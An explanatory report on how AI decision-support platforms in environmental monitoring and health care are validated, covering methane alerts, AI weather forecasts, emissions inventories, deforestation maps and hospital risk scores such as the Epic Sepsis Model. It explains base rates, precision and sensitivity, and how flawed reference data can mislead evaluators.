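# Oversight and validation of AI platforms that advise on environmental and health decisions

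## What the platforms do and who acts on their output

A decision-support platform turns observations into estimates, forecasts, scores or alerts that a person or institution acts on. Weather services, environmental regulators, hospitals, banks and insurers use such platforms. Many of the platforms now contain machine-learning models, which learn patterns from past data instead of following rules written by a programmer. A forecaster may use one to decide whether to warn of a storm, and a nurse to decide which patient to see first. Some health software must meet the requirements of medical-device law before it can be sold. Environmental monitoring has few such requirements and relies mostly on public scoring and custom. Comparing the two sectors can therefore test each one's assumptions about how to validate a platform, who should supervise it and who is responsible for a wrong recommendation.

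### From observation to action

All these platforms follow the same steps. An instrument or record supplies an observation, and a model turns it into an estimate, forecast, score or alert. An action threshold, the probability or score at which a user acts, separates outputs that prompt action from those that do not. A person or institution then acts or decides not to. Errors can enter at any of these steps.

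The UN Environment Programme (UNEP) runs the Methane Alert and Response System (MARS), which looks for large leaks of methane, a strong greenhouse gas, from oil and gas sites. More than 30 satellite instruments have supplied over 1.3 million observations since 2023, according to UNRIC's *AI helping UN detect methane emissions* (2026). AI models separate methane plumes from noise in the images and flag candidate plumes. An analyst checks each candidate, and UNEP notifies nobody until the analyst has confirmed the plume. The government and the company concerned then decide whether to repair the equipment. UNEP says the models let its analysts process 12 to 15 times more data.

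Satellite images from July and August 2024 showed several methane plumes over Neft Daşları, an offshore complex in Azerbaijan. Within weeks, the operator had fitted two of the sources with low-pressure pipes that capture the gas instead of venting it, and it committed to working on the rest. *Operational machine learning for remote spectroscopic detection of CH4 point sources* (2025) reports that the detection model was later applied to archived images of the site, and that its detections and non-detections matched field reports to the MARS team.

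Most MARS alerts draw no response. According to Down To Earth's *Plug the leaks*, MARS sent over 3,500 alerts about leaks in 33 countries between 2022 and October 2025, and the response rate rose from 1% to 12% in a year. UNEP and Bloomberg Philanthropies want it to reach 80% by 2030, a rate that only ten countries had reached when they announced the goal. Baker's *UN satellite programme curbs more than 40 methane ‘super-emitters’ since 2023* reports that 41 large sources in 11 countries have stopped emitting. Those sources had released an estimated 1.2 million tonnes of methane since early 2023. That estimate does not measure the emissions that the repairs prevented.

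The health example is a commercial algorithm that scores patients for their future health needs. Campbell, Oyefolu and colleagues cite it as a warning in *Integrating AI Into Governmental Public Health Decision Making*, drawing on work by Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues. The algorithm uses records of a patient's past care to predict what the patient will cost, and it outputs a risk score. Obermeyer's team, writing in *Science* in 2019, described how the hospital they studied used the score. Patients above the 97th percentile qualified automatically for a programme of extra care. For those above the 55th, the hospital asked the patient's own doctor to consider whether the programme would help.

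The model was flawed because it predicted health care costs as a proxy for health. The American health care system spends less on Black patients than on White patients, so a Black patient could be sicker than a White patient with the same score. Help could therefore go to the wrong people even if every later step worked as designed.

### The main kinds and their users

| Kind of platform | Typical output | Who acts | Decision |
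|---|---|---|---|
| Weather and flood forecasts | Rain, wind or river level, often with a probability | Forecasters and emergency managers; also energy and shipping firms | Issue a warning, evacuate, reroute |
| Satellite monitoring of emissions and land | Alert or map | Regulators and prosecutors; also plant operators and banks | Inspect, repair, refuse a loan |
| Air quality maps | Estimated pollution by district or street | Environment and health agencies, schools | Advise people to stay indoors, restrict traffic |
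| Outbreak detection | Signal of unusual illness, forecast of admissions | Health agencies and elected officials | Investigate, add beds, declare an emergency |
| Hospital risk scores | A patient's risk of deteriorating, for example from sepsis | Nurses and doctors in public and private hospitals | Examine, treat, move to intensive care |
| Insurance review | Estimate of whether a claim meets the insurer's rules | Public and commercial insurers | Pay, refuse, ask for more evidence |

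Most of these rows include both public and commercial users, and public agencies often depend on private suppliers. Orenstein (2025), in *Using AI to Assess and Manage Environmental Risk*, surveyed government uses and found that in many of them an outside vendor provided the system and the expertise. Romania shows why agencies turn to vendors. Its government issues over 400,000 timber transport permits a month, each with four photographs of the load, which leaves 200 human reviewers with 1.6 million photographs, or 8,000 each. A system built with Google and a local firm can process the 400,000 permits in three days. Bangladesh's environment department instead worked with university researchers on a model that finds illegal brick kilns in satellite images, so that officers can choose which to inspect first. Orenstein cautions that the examples give less insight into whether the systems succeeded.

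In an outbreak, the person who acts on a platform's output may have no training in the subject. Campbell and colleagues note that in a large emergency in the United States, elected officials such as state governors sometimes take over, or at least take part in, decisions that health experts usually make. Governors in every state can declare an emergency, which lets them release funds or suspend regulations. A governor reading a forecast of hospital admissions would struggle to notice that the model behind it uses only the previous day's case count and leaves out vaccination rates and the season.

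AI is now in routine public use on a large scale in weather forecasting, a field with trained users and a long habit of checking forecasts. In December 2025 the US weather and ocean agency, NOAA, put three AI-driven systems into operation (NOAA, 2025). The first, AIGFS, is a global model that produces a single forecast. Its developers took Google DeepMind's GraphCast model and trained it further on NOAA's own analyses of the atmosphere. A 16-day forecast takes about 40 minutes and uses 0.3% of the computing used by the agency's physics-based global model.

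The second, AIGEFS, is an ensemble, a set of forecasts for the same moment whose spread indicates uncertainty. It has 31 members and uses 9% of the computing of its physics-based counterpart. NOAA's announcement credited the ensemble with 18 to 24 extra hours of useful forecast but later rated its skill as comparable to the older system's. The third system combines the 31 AI members with 31 physics-based ones, and NOAA reported that this 62-member hybrid outperformed either set alone on most major measures.

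NOAA also reported that the first version of AIGFS predicted the tracks of tropical cyclones better than the older model but their intensity worse, and that the AI ensemble still needed work on the range of outcomes it produces. The intensity problem arises when training measures error point by point. A sharp storm forecast slightly off its true position is then penalised twice, once where it was forecast and once where it struck, so training favours blurred storms with weaker winds. On 27 July 2026 the agency introduced version 1.1 with a different error measure. The National Weather Service's *Implementation of the Artificial Intelligence Global Forecast System (AIGFS) upgrade (v1.1)* (2026) lists better forecasts of cyclone intensity and precipitation, and less blurring, among the results.

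NOAA's own documents are inconsistent about the first version, announced in December. According to the agency's *Change Log*, that version already had the new kind of error measure, and its hurricane intensity forecasts were "comparable" to those of the older model. A forecaster who relied on the log would have trusted the first version's intensity forecasts more than the December announcement justified. TechSpot cites a Weather Service spokesperson who described the AI models as a supplement to the physics-based models, so forecasters have some protection because they can compare the two.

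### False alarms, misses and the base rate

People who act on a platform's alerts face two kinds of error, false alarms, where the platform flags a case but nothing happened, and misses, where it fails to flag a real event. The number of each depends on the model and on the base rate, which is how common the event is.

Suppose 100 of the 10,000 farm plots on a satellite map have lost their forest, a base rate of 1%. The map correctly flags 90 of those 100 plots and wrongly flags 495 (5%) of the other 9,900.

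| | Forest lost | Forest intact | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 90 | 495 | 585 |
| Not flagged | 10 | 9,405 | 9,415 |
| Total | 100 | 9,900 | 10,000 |

Sensitivity is the share of real events that the platform flags, here 90 out of 100, or 90%. Precision, which medical writers call positive predictive value, is the share of flagged cases that are real events, here 90 out of 585, or about 15%. Even with 90% sensitivity, an inspector who visits every flagged plot will find intact forest on more than five visits out of six.

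With s for sensitivity, b for the base rate and f for the share of unaffected cases that the map wrongly flags, precision is

s × b / (s × b + f × (1 − b)).

If the same map is used in a district where 1,000 of the 10,000 plots have lost their forest, it flags 900 real cases and 450 false ones, and its precision rises to 67% even though the model has not changed. Users can therefore learn little from a precision figure measured in another region unless the two regions have similar base rates.

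Overall accuracy is an even worse guide. The map classifies 9,495 of the 10,000 plots correctly, or about 95%, but a map that flagged no plots would be 99% accurate while missing all the deforestation.

Users can raise the threshold for action to get fewer false alarms but more missed hazards, or lower it to do the opposite. Where to set it depends on how much harm each type of error causes and who bears that harm, which the model cannot determine.

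### Finding polluters in China

China has about 72,000 environmental enforcement officers for more than 4 million fixed pollution sources, according to *生态环境部：违法行为日益隐蔽化 推动数智赋能破解环境执法难题* (蒋 and 周, 2026), which reported on a ministry press conference in November. That is at least 55 sites per officer, not counting lorries or illegal dumps. The authorities' AI-assisted enforcement platform combines data from automatic emission monitors, air and water measurements, electricity use and satellite images, and picks out suspicious cases as leads for the officers.

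On-site checks fell by nearly 40% in 2025, while the rate at which they detected problems rose by 10 to 25 percentage points, according to Caixin's *China Uses Satellites and AI to Ramp Up Pollution Crackdown* (2026). Officials attribute the change to satellites, AI and 204,000 remote inspections. The higher detection rate means inspectors chose sites more precisely, but they may have found fewer violations on site in total. With 40% fewer visits, they would have found at least as many as before only if the old detection rate was no higher than 15% (for a 10-point rise) or 37.5% (for a 25-point rise). The remote inspections may have made up any shortfall.

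Some agencies that test vehicle emissions fake the results. The ministry links data from more than 17,000 testing agencies and over 6.3 million heavy vehicles, and its models screen for 20 types of suspected violation. *Advanced tech enabling eco enforcement* (崔, 2026) reported that during 2026 the ministry referred leads on more than 2,300 agencies for verification, and that about 70% of the leads proved accurate. Cases against more than 1,400 agencies followed, and over 50 lost their qualifications.

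The 70% figure is a respectable precision, but it came without a figure for sensitivity, the share of actual violations that the models found. If the models had produced 1,000 leads, 700 of them correct, the true number of violations could have been 800 or 8,000. The ministry also said the share of fraudulent agencies was 48 percentage points lower than in 2024. Taken literally, this means at least 48% of agencies were fraudulent in 2024, which is more plausible if the ministry counted only agencies already under suspicion than if it counted all 17,000. Leads will prove accurate far more often among suspected agencies because fraud is more common there, the same effect as in the farm plots.

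UNEP's methane figures have the opposite gap. According to UNRIC, AI-assisted workflows identified 80–85% of confirmed detections before expert review. That percentage covers only confirmed plumes, so it leaves out leaks that both the models and the analysts missed and is not a true measure of sensitivity.

### Supporting a decision and making it

A platform supports a decision when a person weighs its output with other evidence and could reasonably decide otherwise, and it makes the decision when its output triggers the next step by itself. The methane system clearly supports decisions, as does the central platform that nearly 400 prosecutors' offices in China use to retrieve satellite images of polluted sites. Xinhua's *China's procuratorates use remote sensing in environmental litigations* (2026) describes prosecutors using the images to check leads and corroborate other evidence.

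A Brazilian lending rule is harder to classify. Before granting rural credit, banks must check whether PRODES, the deforestation record that Brazil's space research institute compiles from satellite images, shows clearing on the farm after 31 July 2019. If it does, the owner must produce a permit for the clearing, a plan to restore or regularise the land, or a technical report showing that no clearing took place after that date. Without one of these, the land gets no rural credit (Wisentainer, 2026, *Adiamento de nova regra do crédito rural beneficia propriedades desmatadas no MT*). A loan officer still signs the refusal, but the PRODES record has already made refusal the default, and the farmer has to overturn it. This would be true whether software or a human analyst had drawn the map.

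The rule is meant to punish illegal removal of vegetation, but PRODES records removal whether or not it is legal. The consultancy DATAGRO counted 5.4 million PRODES records on rural properties up to October 2025, and reported a complaint to parliamentarians that clearing pasture or replacing an orchard triggers them. The complaint comes from an interested party, but the distinction between legal and illegal removal is sound. It also applies to a figure that favours stricter lending. Cardoso (2026), in *Crédito rural financiou R$ 92,4 bi em áreas com alertas ambientais*, reported that about 15% of public rural credit from 2019 to 2025, some 831,000 loans, went to properties with alerts for deforestation or degradation. Such an alert does not necessarily mean illegal clearing, as aRede's *Crédito rural financiou R$ 92,4 bi em áreas com alertas ambientais* (2026) notes.

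Nassar (2026), an industry author, writes in *Paradoxo do Prodes, eficiência no monitoramento, lentidão na regularização* that the rule was due in January 2026 and took effect for larger properties on 1 April. In May the regulator issued a new resolution that moved the start to January 2027 for large properties and January 2028 for small ones, according to RegAlert's summary in *CMN Resolution No. 5,303* (2026).

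Who bears the burden of the imaginary farm map's errors depends on who acts on its flags. The map's precision is 15% in either case, because 495 of its 585 flags are false. If the flags go to an inspector, the agency wastes trips on the false ones. If they go to a bank under a rule like Brazil's, 495 owners who cleared nothing must pay for a technical report or lose their credit.

The health score described earlier made some decisions and supported others. Above the 97th percentile it made the decision to offer a place, between the 55th and the 97th it supported a doctor's decision, and below the 55th it prompted nobody to look. That lowest band is easy to overlook because it produces no recommendation to disagree with. A factory that never becomes a lead is also easy to overlook in a country where officers make 40% fewer visits. China plans to reduce human involvement further in the monitoring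 that feeds such leads. 科技日报's *加快推进生态环境领域人工智能技术应用* (2026) reports a target, from a government press conference in August, of a 70% reduction in key parts of the national environmental monitoring network by 2030.

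## What a prediction is checked against

The farm-map example depended on somebody knowing which plots had lost their forest. In practice, evaluators rely on reference data, the measurements or records they compare with a platform's output. Reference data can be misleading in three ways. They may be wrong. They may record a proxy, something easier to measure than what matters, such as cost for the hospital risk score. Or they may share inputs or assumptions with the model, so that the two agree even when both are wrong.

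### A correct model with a poor score

Suppose 100 events happened but the reference lists only 80 of them. Model A finds all 100 and raises no false alarms. The evaluator matches 80 of Model A's flags to the reference and counts the other 20 as false, so the model's measured precision is 80%. Model B finds only the 80 listed events and gets a perfect score.

| | Measured precision | Measured sensitivity | True precision | True sensitivity |
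|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 80% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Model B | 100% | 100% | 100% | 80% |

An evaluator who trusts this reference will choose model B, which misses a fifth of the events. A developer who trains a model on the same records will also make it behave more like B, because the training counts correct predictions of 20 real events as mistakes. More data of the same kind will not reveal the problem, so somebody has to check the 20 disputed cases by another method, such as a site visit. Gaps like this are likely wherever an event enters the record only if someone looked for it, as with pollution violations and undiagnosed illness.

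Official measurements can conflict. The US Department of Energy and the Environmental Protection Agency both tabulate carbon dioxide from American power plants, using different methods. *Comparison of two U.S. power-plant carbon dioxide emissions data sets* (2008) found a 3.5% difference between their totals for 2004. *Bias present in US federal agency power plant CO2 emissions data* (2016) compared the figures for individual plants from 2001 to 2009. The median difference was under 3%, but monthly differences exceeded about 6% at nearly half the plants and about 13% at a fifth of them. The researchers could not tell which agency was wrong, or whether both were. A satellite estimate for a plant could therefore pass a 10% accuracy test against one agency's figure and fail it against the other's.

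### How Climate TRACE estimates emissions

Climate TRACE is a coalition of research groups, non-profit organisations and companies, co-founded by former US vice-president Al Gore. It publishes monthly estimates of greenhouse gas emissions for individual sources around the world, including power plants, and for cities and countries. Satellites cannot measure most of these emissions directly. Lancellotti, Malof and colleagues (2025), in *Closing Gaps in Emissions Monitoring with Climate TRACE*, explain that the coalition instead multiplies quantities that it can estimate or look up:

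activity = capacity × capacity factor

emissions = activity × emission factor

Capacity is the most a facility could produce, and the capacity factor is the share of that amount it actually produces. The emission factor is the amount of gas released per unit of output. For example, a 500-megawatt gas plant could generate at most 4.38 million megawatt-hours a year. With a capacity factor of 0.33 and an emission factor of 0.4 tonnes of carbon dioxide per megawatt-hour, it would emit about 578,000 tonnes a year.

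The Climate Trace coalition uses a machine-learning model to estimate the capacity factor of some power plants from plumes of water vapour in satellite images. *Assessment of the Climate Trace global powerplant CO2 emissions* (Gurney, Aslam and colleagues, 2024) examined data on 8,333 plants worldwide. The coalition had used this method for 12.5% of them. For the rest, it used the national average capacity factor for each fuel.

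*Assessing the accuracy of the Climate Trace global vehicular CO2 emissions* (Gurney, Aslam and Dass, 2026) describes the method for roads, which has more steps. Two neural networks, trained on American traffic counts, predict the daily traffic on each stretch of road from satellite images. Climate TRACE averages their predictions and multiplies by the length of the road to get the distance driven. It then divides that distance among types of vehicle using a national average, and uses a fuel economy for each type to calculate the fuel burned and the carbon released.

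The coalition checks these estimates by comparing single components, such as traffic or electricity generation, with local measurements, and the final figures with other emissions inventories. Lancellotti and colleagues acknowledge that those inventories may never have been independently validated. They also write that they cannot definitively show that their combined estimates are more accurate than any single source.

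### Independent checks on plants and roads

In a 2024 study, Kevin Gurney's group at Northern Arizona University compared Climate TRACE with Vulcan, the group's own inventory of US emissions. For power plants, Vulcan uses federal records of fuel use and monitors in the chimneys. The group matched 1,791 plants by location and name and compared their 2019 emissions.

Climate TRACE had used AI for 65 of those plants. Its estimates for them averaged 1.1% below Vulcan's, but large errors in both directions had cancelled out, and 28 of the 65 were within 20% of Vulcan's. At the 1,726 plants where it had used national averages, its estimates averaged 50% below Vulcan's, and 151 plants (8.7%) were within 20%. The AI method looks clearly better, but the coalition had used it mostly on the largest emitters, so the two groups of plants differ.

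National averages give poor estimates for individual plants because few plants run near the average. Almost a third of the gas plants had a capacity factor of about 0.02, while Climate TRACE used 0.33. If the 500-megawatt plant above really ran at 0.02, it would emit about 35,000 tonnes, less than a sixteenth of the estimated 578,000. Estimates for other plants were too low, so Climate TRACE's total for all 1,726 plants was only 13% below Vulcan's. That may be accurate enough for a national total, but a regulator could not use such estimates to single out a plant.

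The road study compared emissions in US urban areas in 2021, using two releases of Climate TRACE's data.

| Climate TRACE release | Urban areas | Climate TRACE total (million tonnes of carbon) | Vulcan total (million tonnes of carbon) | Mean relative difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Version 1 | 599 | 222.7 | 125.7 | +63.1% |
| Version 2 | 260 | 113.4 | 232.7 | −70.4% |
| Version 2 without its scaling factor | 260 | 348.3 | 232.7 | +37.2% |

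For the last column, Gurney's group divided each difference by the average of the two estimates, not by Vulcan's figure. A city with 50 tonnes in one inventory and 100 in the other would have a relative difference of 67%. The version 2 result therefore means that Climate TRACE's figures were about half of Vulcan's, not 70% lower.

The change from overestimate to underestimate came mainly from Climate TRACE's decision in version 2 to multiply all predicted traffic by 0.3255, which it did to match national totals to EDGAR, a global emissions database. This left American cities with about 36% of the driving that Vulcan's data implied. Climate TRACE also assumed that cars burned more fuel per mile than Vulcan did (20.9 miles per gallon against a median of 27.2 in the version 1 comparison), which offset part of the shortfall. In Northern Arizona University's *Climate scientist finds large errors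 in Al Gore-founded Climate TRACE*, Gurney said the data "significantly underestimate" more than half of fossil-fuel carbon dioxide emissions in US cities. For road traffic, that is true of version 2 but not of version 1.

Climate TRACE (2026) replied three days after the road study appeared. It said the researchers had used data from a two-month period in 2025 when its city figures contained a bug, which it corrected that May. It said its city road emissions figures had since differed from Vulcan's by 6–7% on average, and its county and national figures by no more than 1.4%.

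The correction came more than five months before Gurney's group submitted the paper, so the −70.4% should not be quoted as the error in Climate TRACE's current data. However, Climate TRACE did not identify the bug in its reply, and the paper presents the scaling factor as a deliberate choice of method, so the bug and the scaling factor may not be the same thing. The 6–7% is also the coalition's own calculation, and an average can conceal large errors in individual cities, as it did for the 65 power plants. The two sides give different accounts of their contact, which could both be true. Climate TRACE said the researchers had not approached it about their results, and the paper says the coalition did not answer several enquiries about its documentation.

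Gurney's group has repeated its power plant comparison using newer data and reported "both improved and degraded convergence" with Vulcan (Gurney, Aslam and colleagues, 2026, *Assessing the accuracy of the Climate Trace global vehicular and power plant*).

Gurney's group puts the uncertainty of Vulcan's road emissions at about 14% either way and says the inventory is not ground truth. But the group found an average difference of only 0.13% between those emissions and estimates based on 810 traffic-counting stations. Cities have been warier of Vulcan. ICLEI USA's *U.S. Cities are NOT Vastly Undercounting Emissions* disputed an earlier study that used it, but welcomed such tools where they are appropriate.

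The two inventories also share inputs. Climate TRACE's traffic model was trained on American traffic counts, and Vulcan uses the same kind of counts to distribute emissions among roads. Before scaling, their estimates of the distance driven in US cities differed by only about 11%, but that agreement is weak evidence of the model's accuracy in other countries, where it had no counts to train on. Comparing version 2's national totals with EDGAR would also prove little, because Climate TRACE had scaled its traffic to match EDGAR.

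Commercial ties could make future checks less independent. In the 2024 paper, Gurney disclosed owning shares in Crosswalk Labs, which distributes Vulcan. Climate TRACE announced in its reply that it was working with Crosswalk Labs to refine its road estimates. If that work brings Vulcan data into Climate TRACE, a close match between the two will no longer be an independent test.

### Releasing methane at a known rate

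With methane, researchers can create the event they want a platform to detect. In a controlled-release test, they release gas through a flow meter while a satellite passes over, and compare the satellite-based estimate with the meter reading. In a single-blind test, the teams analysing the images do not know whether any gas was flowing, or how much.

Sherwin, El Abbadi and colleagues (2024), in *Single-blind test of nine methane-sensing satellite systems from three continents*, checked satellite estimates against metered releases of methane in the Arizona desert in late 2022. The meters had a rated uncertainty of 0.25%, far smaller than the errors the researchers were looking for. The researchers released between 0.03 and 1.6 tonnes of methane an hour on some satellite passes and none on others. Six teams produced 134 estimates. The published counts, which cover 121 of them, are 46 correct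 detections, 41 misses, 34 correct reports of no methane and no false alarms. That gives a sensitivity of about 53% and a precision of 100%. Of the estimates of the release rate, 55% were within 50% of the metered rate.

A satellite image shows how much methane is in the air, and analysts need the wind speed to work out how fast it is escaping. The researchers therefore gave the teams wind measurements from the site in a second round and let them revise their estimates. Comparing the two rounds helps separate errors caused by poor wind data from errors in analysing the images.

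The sensitivity and precision may not hold in working oil fields. Sensitivity depended on the release sizes the researchers chose, since larger plumes are easier to detect. Precision benefited from the teams knowing the exact coordinates, which let an analyst ignore a smudge two kilometres away that someone searching a whole oil field would have to consider. Sherwin and colleagues asked for images of the surrounding area for this reason, and concluded that some real plumes would be hard to tell from background artefacts if the location were unknown. They had also designed the site to be nearly ideal, with a desert background and little equipment.

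False alarms do occur in other tests. McManemin, Juéry and colleagues (2026), in *Controlled release testing of commercially available methane emission measurement technologies*, tested eight commercial systems, including satellites, drones and fixed monitors, at a TotalEnergies site in France. False positive rates ranged from 0 to 11%. The worst system's estimates of release size rose by only about 9 kilograms for every 100-kilogram increase in the true release.

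A longer single-blind test ran throughout 2025. According to the supplement to *Unlocking credible space-based methane sensing through a year-long single-blind test*, it involved 12 satellite systems and 15 teams of analysts. One team came from UNEP's methane alert system, so the test covered a working platform. The test also had an independent reference, which the platform's own records of confirmed plumes cannot be.

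The design has two weaknesses. The first is that teams could decline to submit results. The researchers performed 12 releases for MethaneSAT, a satellite that failed in June 2025, but its team submitted nothing, and they did not learn why. If teams that expect to do badly are more likely to withhold results, the published scores will be too favourable. The second weakness is that the researchers revealed the true release rates after each quarter. Teams can use these rates to correct their mistakes, but they can also tune their methods to one site, so later results are less independent than the first. UNEP's team changed how it adjusted wind speed for one instrument in the final quarter, though it is unclear from the supplement whether earlier results prompted the change.

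Small test samples also limit validation. *Global monitoring of methane point sources using deep learning on hyperspectral radiance* (2026) describes a detector that found five of seven controlled releases and picked up signs of a sixth that were too weak to pass its threshold. Five out of seven is 71%, but with so few releases the 95% confidence interval runs from about 29% to 96%. The detector raised no false alarms on other passes over the release sites, which is reassuring about those sites but is little evidence of how often it would raise false alarms at a refinery.

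### Forest maps and the EU deforestation regulation

The EU deforestation regulation bars companies from selling cattle, cocoa, coffee, palm oil, rubber, soya, wood and many products made from them if they come from land deforested after 31 December 2020. Importers must collect the coordinates of the plots where the goods were produced. They can then compare those plots with a map of the world's forests in 2020, such as the one the European Commission's Joint Research Centre publishes at 10-metre resolution. That map is not legally binding, and companies may use other evidence.

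The regulation defines forest as land of more than half a hectare with trees taller than 5 metres and a canopy covering more than 10% of the ground. It excludes land used mainly for farming. A plot of cocoa or coffee grown under shade trees is therefore legally farmland, although it can look like forest from above. Tree cover is used here as a proxy for land use.

If a farmer has grown cocoa under the same trees since 2010 but the map shows the plot as forest in 2020, a company's software will detect the cocoa and report deforestation, even though nobody has cut anything down. If the map instead leaves out a real forest, its owner can fell it in 2022 and pass the check.

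An overall accuracy figure can hide such errors. Suppose map makers test 10,000 points, of which 200 are shaded cocoa or coffee. If the map is wrong at half of those 200 points and at 3% of the others, it makes 394 errors and is 96% accurate. That figure would impress a buyer, but a farmer with shaded cocoa has only an even chance of having the plot mapped correctly. The test may also miss some of these errors, because map makers often get their reference data from people who interpret sharper satellite images, and those people can mistake shaded cocoa for forest too. A visit to the plot would show which it is.

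Location errors also affect small farms more. If the recorded position of a square one-hectare plot is 10 metres off to one side, 10% of the plot appears to lie on the neighbour's land. If someone cleared forest there after 2020, the check may flag the wrong farmer. The same 10-metre error on a square 100-hectare farm would affect only 1% of its area.

A wrong flag does not automatically prevent a sale, because the farmer can offer old photographs, planting records or a site visit as evidence. But as with Brazil's rural credit rule, the burden of proof has moved to the farmer. A company that buys from thousands of smallholders may find it cheaper to drop a flagged farm than to investigate, and the farmer would then lose access to European buyers without having broken any rule.

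The EU postponed the start of these obligations in 2024 and again in December 2025. The second postponement set the date at 30 December 2026 for large and medium-sized companies and 30 June 2027 for most small ones.

### Cost in place of medical need

The health-risk score that Obermeyer's team studied in 2019 was flawed, but unlike an inaccurate map, it predicted its chosen outcome, spending, well. The team compared 6,079 patients who identified as Black with 43,539 who identified as White. Patients in the two groups who had the same score went on to have about the same costs. A hospital that checked the score against spending would have found no racial bias.

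The team then checked the prediction against illness. At the threshold for automatic extra care, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions and White patients 3.8. Care for Black patients cost $1,801 less a year than care for White patients with the same number of conditions. In a simulation, the researchers replaced healthier White patients above the threshold with sicker Black patients below it until the gap in illness closed. This raised the share of Black patients among those who qualified from 17.7% to 46.5%.

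To test whether the choice of outcome was the cause, the team trained new models on the same patient records and changed only what the models predicted. Black patients made up 14.1% of the highest-risk group when the model predicted total cost, and 26.7% when it predicted the number of active chronic conditions.

A count of chronic conditions is also an imperfect reference, because a patient who rarely sees a doctor may have undiagnosed illnesses. If Black patients had less access to care, the count would miss more of their illness, and the true gap would be wider than the one the researchers measured. The researchers also looked at laboratory results and blood pressure, which do not depend on a diagnosis, and found that Black patients were sicker by those measures too at the same score. These measurements still require a clinic visit, so they can also miss illness in patients who rarely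 get care.

The algorithm's manufacturer confirmed the bias in its own data on about 3.7 million patients. The manufacturer and the researchers then tried a score that combined predictions of health and cost, which reduced the excess illness among Black patients at a given score by 84%. In an October 2019 letter, New York's financial and health regulators asked UnitedHealth Group, whose subsidiary Optum sold the algorithm, to investigate.

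## Whether accuracy carries over to new places, patients and years

Good reference data show how accurate a platform was on the cases tested. A hospital that installs a risk score, or a country that adopts a flood forecast, needs to know how accurate the tool will be on its own patients or rivers in future years.

### Four kinds of validation

In internal validation, developers test a model on cases they set aside from the places and period that supplied the training data. External validation tests a finished model on data from places, people or years that were not used to build it. When only the years are new, researchers call the test temporal validation. Local validation is external validation at the site that will use the model.

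| Kind | What is new in the test data | Claim it supports |
|---|---|---|
| Internal | Individual cases | The model has learned patterns and not just memorised its training cases |
| Temporal | Years | The patterns lasted at the same sites through the years tested |
| External, at other sites | Places and people | The patterns hold in at least some places outside the training data |
| Local | The user's own site | The model worked here, with this site's patients, equipment and records |

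Internal validation can be unreliable when the training and test data contain related cases. Two gauges a few kilometres apart on one river record almost the same flow, so training a model on one and testing it on the other is close to testing it on its training data. In *AIFL*, Taccari, Tazi and colleagues (2026) describe a river model from the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF). They removed 2,007 near-duplicates from a public collection of 22,371 gauges, partly to avoid this problem.

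### Why accuracy falls on transfer

Differences in patients, care practices and data quality limit how well sepsis models transfer between hospitals, according to the review *Transforming sepsis management* (2025). A different base rate of sepsis changes a model's precision, as with the farm map. A different mix of patients can also make it harder to tell who has sepsis, as on a cancer ward, where many patients have abnormal temperatures and blood counts for reasons other than infection.

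The inputs may differ too. Developers often train river models on reanalysis, a reconstruction of past weather made with hindsight, but a working model has to run on weather forecasts. Hydrologists commonly score river models by Nash–Sutcliffe efficiency (NSE):

NSE = 1 − (sum of squared forecast errors) / (sum of squared differences between the observed flow and its average)

On the Nash-Sutcliffe efficiency (NSE) scale, a perfect forecast scores 1 and predicting the river's average flow every day scores 0. Taccari and colleagues gave their finished model weather forecasts made one to ten days ahead and changed nothing else. Its median NSE was 0.53 with one-day forecasts and fell below zero with forecasts made more than five days ahead.

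Hospitals record data differently. One may order a blood count as soon as a patient arrives while another waits, so the same model has the result at only one of them.

Treatment can change the outcome that a model predicts. Imagine a model that flags 400 patients, 100 of whom would develop sepsis if nobody intervened, so its precision is 25%. If nurses respond to the alerts and prevent 50 of those cases, the records will show 50 cases among the 400 flagged patients, and the measured precision will fall to 12.5% because the alerts helped patients.

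### The Epic Sepsis Model

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection in which organs begin to fail. Epic Systems, which sells electronic record software to hospitals, released a model in 2018 that scores each patient's risk of sepsis from 0 to 100. Hundreds of American hospitals adopted it.

Developers usually report such a model's discrimination, meaning how well it ranks patients, as the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUC). The AUC is the probability that the model scores a randomly chosen patient with the condition higher than a randomly chosen patient without it. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. Epic's fact sheet gave an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83 for its sepsis prediction model, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Epic’s widely used sepsis prediction model performs worse than claimed, research finds*.

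Andrew Wong and colleagues at the University of Michigan tested the Epic Sepsis Model on their own hospital's patients and found an AUC of 0.63, in a study published in *JAMA Internal Medicine* in 2021. HealthDay's *Clinical Benefit of Epic Sepsis Model in Question* (2021) reports that the study covered 38,455 hospital stays by 27,697 patients between December 2018 and October 2019. The model raised alerts in 6,971 stays (18%). Sepsis occurred in 2,552 stays, and the model flagged 843 of them, for a sensitivity of 33% and a precision of 12%.

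The choice of reference data accounts for part of the gap. Epic had identified sepsis from billing codes, while the Michigan team used clinical criteria. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the researchers said Epic's analysis was not wrong but called a definition based on billing codes alone "imprecise". The model also used antibiotic orders as an input. A clinician who orders antibiotics probably suspects infection already, so a rise in the score after the order counts as a correct prediction but comes too late to help.

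The first version's accuracy also varied between hospitals, and was lower at those with more sepsis, more patients with several conditions and more cancer patients, according to the University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model’s ability to predict depends on hospital factors*.

Epic released a second version of its sepsis prediction model in November 2022. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (2026) describes it as an ensemble of decision trees that learns from each customer's patients. It is trained to predict sepsis as defined by Sepsis-3, a clinical definition that combines suspected infection with failing organs. By August 2025, 95 organisations with 731 hospitals used this version, and more than 100 still used the first.

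Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) reported those adoption figures in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*. They tested version 2 on 227,091 patient visits at four American health systems. For each system, they chose the alert threshold that caught 60% of the sepsis cases in the analysis.

| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
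| AUC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Threshold score for 60% sensitivity | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Base rate of sepsis in the analysis | 4.1% | 6.4% | 3.5% | 1.8% |
| Precision | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
| Sepsis cases left out for lack of an early blood count | 30.1% | 15.4% | 9.8% | 20.0% |

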